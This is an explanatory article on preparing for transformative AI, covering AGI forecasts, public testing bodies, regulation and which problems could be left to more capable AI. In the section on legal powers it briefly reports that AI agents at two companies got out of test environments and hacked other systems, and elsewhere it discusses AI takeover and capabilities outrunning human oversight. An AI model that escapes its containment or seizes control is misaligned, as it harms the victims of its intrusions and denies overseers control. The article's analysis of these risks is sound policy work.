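# Preparing for transformative AI: building institutional readiness or waiting for the benefits

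## What does it mean to prepare for transformative AI?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. No AI built so far has done that, but many researchers, company leaders and officials expect that some future AI will. They disagree about what to do beforehand. Some would build public institutions, defences and emergency plans now. Others consider much of that work premature, worry that it delays large benefits, or expect more capable AI to do it better and more cheaply. They disagree partly about facts and partly because they use the same words differently. For example, two people who are both "for waiting" can want quite different things.

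### Transformative AI and AGI

The term "transformative AI" goes back to Holden Karnofsky, who used it in 2016 for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that forecasters often translate this into a measurable outcome, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. The definition concerns AI's effects on the world and leaves open how the AI works. The research group Convergence Analysis gives examples that don't require a machine with all-round human ability, such as specialised AI that ends energy scarcity or a malicious person who uses AI to design and spread a lethal virus.

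Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. This definition concerns ability, so AGI could exist for some time inside the company that built it and change very little outside.

People disagree widely about what counts as AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives one of the more exact definitions. It requires a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. At the other extreme, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September 2026 that AGI "has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same after the release of the company's GPT-6 Astra model.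 The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

### Capability, deployment and social change

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that forecasters often treat as one. The first is capability, when a system can first do something, probably inside a laboratory. The second is deployment, when organisations build that capability into products and routines that many people use. The third is social transformation, which begins when productivity, jobs, security or relations between states measurably change. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on work until 2045 may therefore both be right.

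Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will follow the same schedule, because companies can distribute software almost instantly (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months) and because a capable enough system might help deploy itself. Nobody has observed the lag for AGI, so the example of electricity shows only that a long lag is possible.

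The stages matter because different kinds of preparation have to start at different stages. A security agency has to watch for the first appearance of a dangerous capability, since one attacker with early access may be enough to cause harm. A labour ministry can usually follow what happens in workplaces and adjust. The adaptation window is the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, when defenders can still build protection before most attackers have the tool. In wargames that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

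### What preparing buys

Preparing for transformative AI means giving something up now to gain an ability that an institution may use later. The readiness cost is the money, staff time and compliance work that preparation requires, plus any benefits it delays.

Preparation takes several forms. Institutional readiness is the staff, legal powers, information and procedures that an institution needs to act well when AI changes its task. For example, a medicines regulator has some of this readiness if it employs people who can assess an AI-designed drug. Defensive investment is spending that reduces the chance of accidents and successful attacks, or the damage they cause, without restricting AI itself. Patching hospital software is an example. Much of this spending aims to build resilience, which is a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. Edge-case planning prepares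 for unlikely but severe events, such as an outbreak of an engineered disease while hospital networks are down.

Early adoption is also a form of preparation. It means using AI regularly before tools, rules and working practices have settled. A hospital that does this will face errors and retraining, but its staff may learn what the systems can and cannot do before the hospital relies on them heavily.

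Two ideas from economics help compare these forms of preparation with one another and with doing nothing. Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative given up. For example, €10 million spent on an emergency team cannot also be spent on shortening a surgical waiting list. Expected value is the average result of a choice, with each outcome weighted by its probability, so a 5% chance of preventing a €400 million loss has an expected value of €20 million.

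Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose a health ministry can buy a diagnostic system for €30 million and thinks it is equally likely to save €100 million or nothing. Buying today has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 30 = €20 million. If the ministry can instead wait a year for trial results and buy only if they are good, the expected value is 0.5 × (100 − 30) = €35 million. The €15 million difference is the option value, before subtracting whatever patients lose during that year.

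In this example the ministry keeps its option by holding back, but other options exist only if someone funds them early. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that society "may need the option to buy time" if AI comes to automate AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, because the world lacks those tools today, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. Option value can therefore count in favour of spending as well as against it, depending on which choice would otherwise be lost.

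### Three things called waiting

One way to wait is to delay spending on readiness until evidence arrives. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes the difficulty of deciding when to act as an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Whether those two mistakes are equally harmful is a separate question.

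An institution that is waiting for evidence can still prepare by agreeing in advance on a trigger, an observable event that will lead it to review a plan or put it into effect. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who assume AGI is far off should revisit their assumptions if AI systems complete several-week software projects on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

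A second kind of waiting is to delay adopting AI tools until they mature. The purpose is to avoid waste and error in one's own organisation, which has no bearing on whether the wider world needs defences. The third kind, deferral, is to leave a problem to be solved later with the help of more capable AI, which makes sense only if the problem can wait.

Imagine a health ministry official deciding on three proposals: software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, a permanent team to detect engineered pathogens, and a ten-year search for new antibiotics. The official postpones the software for two years because hospitals would have to retrain staff every time the product changed. The official hires the detection team at once because recruiting staff and obtaining legal powers take longer than an outbreak allows, and funds the antibiotic search because resistant infections are killing patients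 now. This official favours waiting for mature tools but rejects the other two kinds of waiting.

People who delay different things could all describe themselves as patient. A colleague might install the software today and hire the team but cancel the antibiotic search, expecting AI to do ten years of that work in one year. This colleague defers the search and delays nothing else. A finance official might approve the software and the search but hold back the team until somebody shows that the threat is real.

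Their choices also depend on when they expect AI to outperform the best scientists. A short forecast strengthens the case for deferring some problems and weakens the case for waiting for evidence about others. If such AI arrives in 2028, cancelling the antibiotic search does little harm, but postponing the detection team looks reckless. If it arrives in 2050, cancelling the search leaves patients without new drugs for more than two decades, while a detection team hired today may spend years watching for something that current tools cannot produce.

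### What AI can do now, and how far forecasts differ

AI in late 2026 is well beyond what most experts expected. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. That month OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions. It scored 99.9% when run with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. Any single figure needs careful interpretation because the surrounding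 software can change a score this much.

Forecasts of the next steps differ by decades. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, has some of the shortest timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately and substantially slow down. They mean roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028.

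Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). He uses "AGI" to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.

AI researchers as a group have given much later dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in October 2025, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers. The survey ran from 5 to 24 October 2023, so the results are three years old. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date for the full automation of labour, when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, was 2116.

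The later date, 2116, is poor evidence about when society will change. Both survey questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the 69 years between the two dates are not a lag between capability and use, although Sarma and colleagues describe the later date as one that requires economic deployment. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close together, and Grace and colleagues do not know why they are not. Phrasing also affected answers elsewhere in the survey. Researchers who named the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of mastering every task put it 17 years away, while the answers of others, who gave probabilities for fixed years, implied 34 years.

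A newer panel still expects AGI relatively late. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong records of prediction) when most of the panel would agree that AGI, by the strict definition above, exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, expected it in 2050; the median superforecaster said 2047. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the experts gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039. This panel and Lifland and colleagues disagree about how fast AI is advancing. Robotics cannot explain most of the gap between their forecasts, because the institute's definition leaves out physical work.

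The same experts expect society to change before 2050. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI will be at least as important as agriculture by 2040, and another 35% chance that it will be about as important as electricity. Some of them evidently expect very large changes without AGI, or before everyone agrees that AI has become AGI.

The most important evidence behind the AI Futures Project's November forecast is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused most of the gain. But METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, which is a wide range to base a date on. The group's forecasts also change too quickly for a ministry that budgets once a year to follow. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved one author's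 median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, after only three months.

Forecasts of later dates have been less accurate so far. In another survey, in December 2024, the median answer from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize standing until about 2054. OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes solution less than two years later. Todd compared 18 months of predictions with events and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the pace of AI progress most, experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. What the leaders promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. These predictions were about AI's capabilities, but on the economy, most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

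## What would well-prepared public institutions be able to do?

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, so a government that prepares for a single date will probably choose the wrong one. Sarma and colleagues suggest starting with investments that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through methods unlike today's. For governments, they list technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track trends, and forums for international coordination. A government with all of these could test a model before release and notice dangerous capabilities early. It would still need information that only developers have, and legal powers it could use at short notice.

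### Testing models before release

A dangerous capability matters from its first appearance, so Sarma and colleagues argue that governments need to run security tests before a model is released. This requires access to the unreleased model and staff who can design the tests.

Developers run tests too, but they have an interest in the results. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. OpenAI funded the development of the FrontierMath test and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results.

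Britain set up a public testing body, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of pre-release vulnerabilities in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The institute has recruited top technical people although it pays less than private companies. Several other national institutes use its testing software, Inspect.

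The institute's weak point is its access to models. It has no legal power to make companies share them, so it depends on the companies' goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access came back after 17 days, but the request had interrupted the work of a skilled team that Britain had spent three years building.

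The EU has had more trouble getting access. Nič (2026), in *Evropa a špičková AI*, writes that Anthropic first gave Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, to selected American partners in April 2026 so that they could prepare defences. The EU's cybersecurity agency negotiated for months for a promise of access. In September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) put the delay at three months. If attackers get similar tools soon after the first release, a delay that long could use up much of the adaptation window.

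### Tracking capabilities and getting information from developers

Tracking is easier than testing before release because much of it needs only publicly available models. The main difficulty is that tests become less useful as models improve. When researchers introduced MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, in 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and since then the leading models have scored so close together that the exam barely distinguishes them. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests with new questions every month, secret question sets, and records of how AI performs on real work. They also warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

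Monitoring AI trends and effects requires steady funding and a permanent team more than new law. The European Commission plans an AI Observatory to follow trends and assess AI's effects in particular sectors.

Some of the most useful information never becomes public. Sarma and colleagues consider how much AI speeds up AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains, and only the developers can measure it well. A company that is the only one to publish such figures may help its competitors or attract regulators. The researchers therefore suggest that companies agree on common measurements, possibly through information-sharing agreements that governments help arrange.

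The directors of the AI Security Institute consider the matter urgent. De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), sent at the end of November, warns that AI self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the directors believe AI's capabilities could outrun human oversight, though they are highly uncertain.

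Three American states have made some disclosure compulsory. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, starts at the same time. It is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

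The reporting deadlines matter most for incidents that spread. If an AI agent breaks into other organisations' systems, a report after 72 hours may still help potential victims, while one after 15 days will mostly help investigators. Neither deadline gives a government warning of a capability before it causes an incident. Audits could give that warning if auditors see unreleased models, but the audits begin a year after the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher to exist.

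### Using legal powers quickly

The EU took 27 months to go from setting up an AI office to having powers it could use, not counting the time spent negotiating the law. It set up the European AI Office in May 2024 to implement and enforce the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *What the EU does*. The Commission could not evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market or fine their providers until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that is €600 million, while the New York fine for a first violation would be negligible.

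The Commission soon had its first chance to test these powers, after OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and in early December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover such testing because it exempts research. If they are right, the Commission has strong powers over models on the market but much weaker powers over the laboratories where new dangers first appear.

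Britain has the opposite problem, with expert staff but few legal powers. The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside a ministry, so it can warn ministers but cannot order a company to do anything. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) said he was overstating the position, because a developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit rather than a ban. Pressure on ministers has continued, and in December the Institute for Government's *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* examined what Burnham's government can do to navigate the risks.

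Labour ministries, like AI regulators, need powers in advance. They can usually adjust as jobs change, but Sarma and colleagues point out that they must build the means of helping workers before the need arises. Better unemployment insurance, retraining places and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs take years of legislation and administration. If AI displaced large numbers of office workers within a year, a ministry without these systems would be unable to help them, even though it knew who they were.

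### Coordinating with other states

Technical cooperation has gone further than political agreement. Ten other countries have set up bodies similar to the British institute, often with British help. Shared software such as Inspect lets them repeat one another's tests, and a small country can use results that it lacks the resources to produce.

Agreeing on what to do with the results takes longer. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt a compact on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, with principles that include human control, transparency and independent verification of how companies develop AI. The leaders do not meet until November 2027, and Burnham said the world could not wait until then to act. A signed compact would still need inspectors and ways to verify companies' work without exposing trade secrets. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe verification as underdeveloped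 and want the institute to consider a research programme on it. They think Britain could act as an honest broker because it is not one of the two AI superpowers.

### How the proposals differ

Sarma and colleagues write mainly for the US government, which has the leading developers within its borders. They want it to keep its competitive advantage while it builds expertise, so it should continue to support research and computing infrastructure regardless of the forecasts. They assume that a government with good relations and good staff can get access to frontier models.

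European planners cannot assume they will have access to frontier AI, and *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) treats guaranteed access as crucial. The economist Monika Schnitzer convened the project, and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank, edited the text. No company, government or EU institution paid for it, and not every contributor endorses all of it. According to trend.at's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* (2026), the group warns that the EU could become irrevocably dependent on a handful of foreign governments and individuals.

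The strategy's main remedy is a trade called "compute for access". American and Chinese companies urgently need places to build data centres. A European country would offer land, fast permits and electricity, and in return the company would guarantee access to its models on the same terms as its domestic customers receive, including programmes open only to selected users. If the company broke the contract, it could lose its favourable electricity supply or, in the extreme case, its chips. The strategy also aims to raise Europe's share of global AI computing capacity from about 5% to 15% by 2030. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one*, notes that this means tripling the share while the world total keeps growing.

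A contract with a company would not bind that company's government. On 12 June 2026 the US government temporarily restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's two most capable models, and Anthropic responded by switching them off for every customer. A company with a data centre in France would have a reason to argue against such an order, but would still have to obey it.

Both proposals call for more technical experts in government. Sarma and colleagues look for measures that make sense on any timeline, while the European group writes for a scenario in which transformative AI arrives before 2030 and wants decisions this year. Nič reports that the group calls this timeline contestable, along with its claims about the importance of access and about Europe's dependence. The group argues that preparation cannot wait until transformative AI arrives, because data centres take years to build and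 institutions change even more slowly. The think tank CFG works more like RAND. Its *AI Preparedness* offers twenty policy options for Europe, tested against five scenarios that range from a plateau in AI progress to AI that automates its own improvement.

The proposals also include items with very different costs. Hiring 100 evaluators at €200,000 a year each, including overheads, would cost a government €60 million over three years, plus the cost of computing. The European group estimates that a serious attempt to catch up with the leading developers would cost about €800 billion over its first three years, more than 13,000 times as much, and it considers a half-hearted attempt probably the worst option. A government can reasonably hire the evaluators without believing any particular forecast, but it would need considerable confidence that transformative AI will arrive soon to spend the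 €800 billion.

### The charge of premature regulation

Critics of early action usually object more to rules than to hiring staff. Their first complaint is that rules favour companies that are already large. Suppose publishing a safety framework, reporting incidents and preparing for audits takes 20 people at $300,000 each, or $6 million a year. A company with $600 million in revenue would spend 1% of it on compliance, while a company with $60 billion would spend 0.01%. New York's $500 million threshold protects start-ups, but not the mid-sized companies most likely to challenge the leaders. Rules can also discourage developers from publishing models for others to use and modify, which would leave even more power with a few laboratories.

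Early rules may also lock in the wrong requirements. If a legislature in 2021 had required special checks for any model that scored above 80% on MMLU, the threshold would have seemed suitably high. Within a few years it would have covered most leading models, whether or not they were dangerous. The American state laws reduce this risk by having developers write and publish their own safety frameworks, but this flexibility also lets a developer write a weak framework and comply with it.

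Restrictions can hurt people who are trying to defend themselves. According to Nič, the shutdown in June left European companies and authorities without a tool they needed to prepare for the most sophisticated attacks. That restriction came from a government decision about foreign access, not a safety law, but a badly drafted safety law could have the same effect. For instance, a rule against AI that finds software vulnerabilities would also stop a hospital from using AI to find vulnerabilities in its own systems.

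Finally, few people can do the work of administering rules. If a government has 40 engineers who can evaluate frontier models and assigns ten of them to checking companies' paperwork, it loses a quarter of its testing capacity. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call technical staff the British institute's most critical asset and warn against spreading them across too many tasks. They argue that the institute should not become a research funder or lead the public sector's own use of AI.

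Measurements of what these laws cost are hard to find. Sarma and colleagues list compliance costs among the dangers of premature regulation but give no figure, and they point out that nobody can count the innovations that researchers never pursued. New York's and Illinois's laws have not taken effect, and California's has applied for 11 months. Claims that these laws are ruinous or cheap therefore rest mostly on reasoning so far. Claims about their benefits do too, because an incident report prevents harm only if it changes somebody's behaviour.

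Sarma and colleagues also object to a common argument for acting early, that being unprepared is worse than being overprepared. Taken to an extreme, this argument justifies almost any expense, since anyone can defend one more precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe. The comparison has to include what else institutions could do with the same resources.

### Does expertise restrict nobody?

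Supporters of early preparation usually argue that governments can build expertise and monitor AI without restricting anyone. If transformative AI does not arrive until 2050, governments will have paid early for evaluators and tests that they can use anyway. A health ministry that employs people who understand AI will buy better software even if AI progress stops.

The reply is convincing for hiring, public research and tests of released models. The British institute has worked for three years without any power to compel companies, and it has still found weaknesses that developers could fix. It spends money on salaries and computing, and it takes staff away from other work. Some of them might otherwise have worked on safety inside a company.

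The reply is less convincing for testing before release. Voluntary access restricts nobody, but it can easily stop, as the events of September showed. Compulsory access is more reliable but imposes a duty on developers. A legislature could keep that duty light by requiring developers to hand over a model two weeks before release but letting them release it whatever the tests find. Developers would spend some staff time and accept some risk of leaks, but they need not delay the release if they hand the model over during their own final checks. Requiring official approval before release would be much more restrictive.

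Information also has little value if it cannot change a decision. Developers usually have their own reasons to fix a security flaw that evaluators find. But if evaluators find that a profitable model is too dangerous to release, the developer may still have an interest in releasing it, and a government without legal powers can only ask it not to. A government can therefore act on what it learns without restricting anyone mainly when companies would have cooperated anyway. In the hardest cases, it needs some power to restrict them.

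A government can still build its team of evaluators and its legal powers at different times. Evaluators are useful from the first month, and they can help lawmakers avoid requirements that will soon be out of date. But a government that waits for its evaluators to settle every question before it starts on the law may run out of time. If it began in December 2026 and took as long as the EU did to go from setting up an office to having working powers, it would be ready in March 2029. Sarma and colleagues accept that many preparations would mature too late on the shortest forecasts, so they would begin immediately with whatever a government can do quickly.

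## Which problems can be left to more capable AI?

New laws and institutions take years to build, and some people doubt that humans should do most of this work. They argue that if AI will soon be far better than people at solving problems, we should concentrate on making that AI safe and leave the other problems until it exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) set out this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, accepting it for some problems and rejecting it for many others.

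### The argument

The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans, and alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals that people intend. It has three steps:

1. If superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take control, and whatever else people prepared will be wasted.
2. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve their other problems.
3. Either way, the only problem that needs work now is alignment.

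Deferral can save a lot of money. Suppose ten researchers, each costing €150,000 a year, start on a problem that will take them five years. If AI arrives after three years and solves it in a week, their employer has spent €4.5 million and gained only what the researchers learned.

Most of the disagreement is about the second step, which assumes that the other problems will still be solvable when aligned superintelligence arrives and that whoever controls the AI will want to solve them.

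### Ciphers and theorems

In autumn 2026, people with little knowledge of codebreaking began using AI to solve ciphers that had gone unread for centuries. Carter Church, an AI engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The work took six hours and could have taken weeks without digital tools, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in mid-October that people using AI had cracked most of them since mid-September.

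Computer science offers a harder example. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Researchers had wanted such an algorithm for decades, but their best methods were either very slightly slower or relied on randomness. The three wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they then checked and simplified the work. Aaronson (2026), who is married to the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that she had spent roughly two years on the same problem.

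These problems suited AI unusually well. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Breen (2026) suggests checking whether experts have already identified the problem, whether the data are digitised and, most importantly, whether anyone can clearly prove or disprove a proposed solution. Decipherment meets the last criterion because a proposed solution either produces sensible text or doesn't. Tomokiyo expects a few ciphers to remain unsolved for years because AI has less relevant data for them.

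Waiting also did very little harm. No one suffered because the Napoleonic letter lay in an archive for two centuries, and engineers already had algorithms almost as fast as the new one.

Even in mathematics, people can struggle to keep up with AI's answers. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October and that humans had understood almost none of the proofs a day later. One proof settled the Unique Games Conjecture. Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for many years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Mathematicians could rely on the result before they understood it because the proof came with a certificate from Lean, software that checks proofs mechanically. No comparable software exists for a treaty or a pandemic plan, so ministers who received one from a superintelligent adviser would have to work through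 it themselves or take it on trust.

### Problems that do not wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years, which they call an intelligence explosion. Human decisions would not speed up to match. They compare this situation to living through all the inventions of the past century while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

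They still accept that some work can wait. If AI soon transforms drug discovery, searching for drug candidates by hand today will help only until then. The pair also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes people's preferences, which they expect to come late. They would still like a few people to develop expertise in both.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's first objection is that some problems will arise before AI can help with them. AI may be able to distort public debate before it can competently deal with the distortion. A small group might also use AI well short of superintelligence to seize control of a country or an AI company. If the same group later controls superintelligence, nobody else can use it to restore the balance. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise before the danger of a takeover by AI itself, since a takeover would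 be easier for AI with the help of willing humans who already hold power.

For some other problems, the chance to solve them will pass before they arise. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons that could affect how many drones they build later. The pair expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Treaties take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not shorten that much. Politicians and chief executives also tend to keep their jobs for years, so those in office when superintelligence arrives may still be there for the most important decisions.

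Some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will hold power. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could agree in advance that whoever builds superintelligence first will share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it. The expected share is the same, but the first fifth is worth more to a country than the last. If the value of a share is its square root, the guarantee is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while the gamble is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. After one side has won, giving away a fifth would lower the value of the winner's share from 1 to √0.8, or about 0.89, and bring it nothing in return.

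The winner would therefore have a reason to break the agreement, and perhaps nobody could enforce it by then. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such a promise is very hard to make credible, and they hope AI can help. Until somebody designs a way to enforce it, this bargain is a weaker reason to act early than the long lead times of ordinary treaties.

They also want people to work now to influence when superintelligent help arrives and who gets it. Researchers can collect the data that specialised AI will need, and governments can change the procurement and privacy rules that would keep advanced AI out of ministries. Developers can decide how an AI adviser should respond to, for instance, an order from a US president that may conflict with the Constitution. Wider access matters too, because a small group with sole use of superintelligent advice would be hard to hold to account. People who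 plan to defer everything else have the most reason to support this work, since their plan fails if the help is late or reaches only a few people.

### Four questions, four problems

The case for deferring a particular problem depends mostly on four questions:

- Will serious harm occur before AI can prevent it?
- Does the solution depend on slow steps, such as trials, construction or negotiation, or on an opportunity that will disappear?
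- Can people check the AI's answer?
- Will whoever controls the AI want to use it on this problem?

**Drug discovery.** The search for drug candidates is mostly reasoning and computing, and laboratories can check the results, but patients suffer while they wait. Suppose a conventional search would find a good candidate in eight years, while advanced AI would need one year. If that AI arrives in three years, it finds the candidate in year four and the conventional search achieves nothing. If it arrives in 12 years, the conventional search finds the candidate five years sooner. With a 70% chance of the early date and a 30% chance of the late one, the conventional search brings the drug forward by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 years on average. For a drug that saves 10,000 lives a year, that is 15,000 lives, so a 70% chance that AI will arrive early is not enough to justify cancelling the search.

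Trials and approval are harder to defer. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to accelerate less where research requires slow or expensive experiments, as drug development does. Official procedures also take time. A key US meeting on authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator had to give 15 days' public notice. A health ministry that expects AI to find many new drug candidates might reasonably spend less on searching and more on trial sites.

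Diplomats negotiating an arms treaty could leave some technical questions to later AI, such as how inspectors can verify compliance without learning military secrets. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI negotiators that share confidential information with each other, agree on a deal and forget the rest. Governments would still have to decide whether to trust the result, and a country that has pulled ahead by then will have less reason to accept limits. Agreeing early is risky too, because a badly written treaty could also last 60 years. States can reduce that risk by making the terms conditional. For space, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest limits that apply only once an intelligence explosion has begun or the space economy has reached 1% of the size of Earth's.

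**Biosecurity.** AI may well be able to help someone make a pathogen long before it can manage a pandemic. Later AI might design a vaccine in days, and scientists could test it, but people would still have to manufacture and distribute it. Nearly everyone who controls advanced AI would want to stop an outbreak. A government can therefore leave vaccine design until later, but it can't wait to build factories and detection systems.

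**Concentration of power** is the problem least suited to being left to more capable AI, because the people who need restraining may be the ones who control the AI. It also shows that the word "aligned" is ambiguous. An AI that faithfully obeys its owner would not seize power for itself, which is enough to avoid the disaster in the argument's first step. But the second step requires an AI that solves everyone's problems, and an obedient AI does that only if its owner wants it to.

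Some ways of restraining AI companies will also disappear. Machine learning researchers can influence these companies today by refusing to work for any that cross certain lines, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that researchers form a union to do so. The researchers would lose most of that influence once AI could do their jobs.

### What METR found at Anthropic

How long people have to prepare depends on how quickly AI improves, and AI now contributes to its own improvement. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On Anthropic's version of an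 index that combines many tests, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding 19 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The estimate depends heavily on the method. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

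If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

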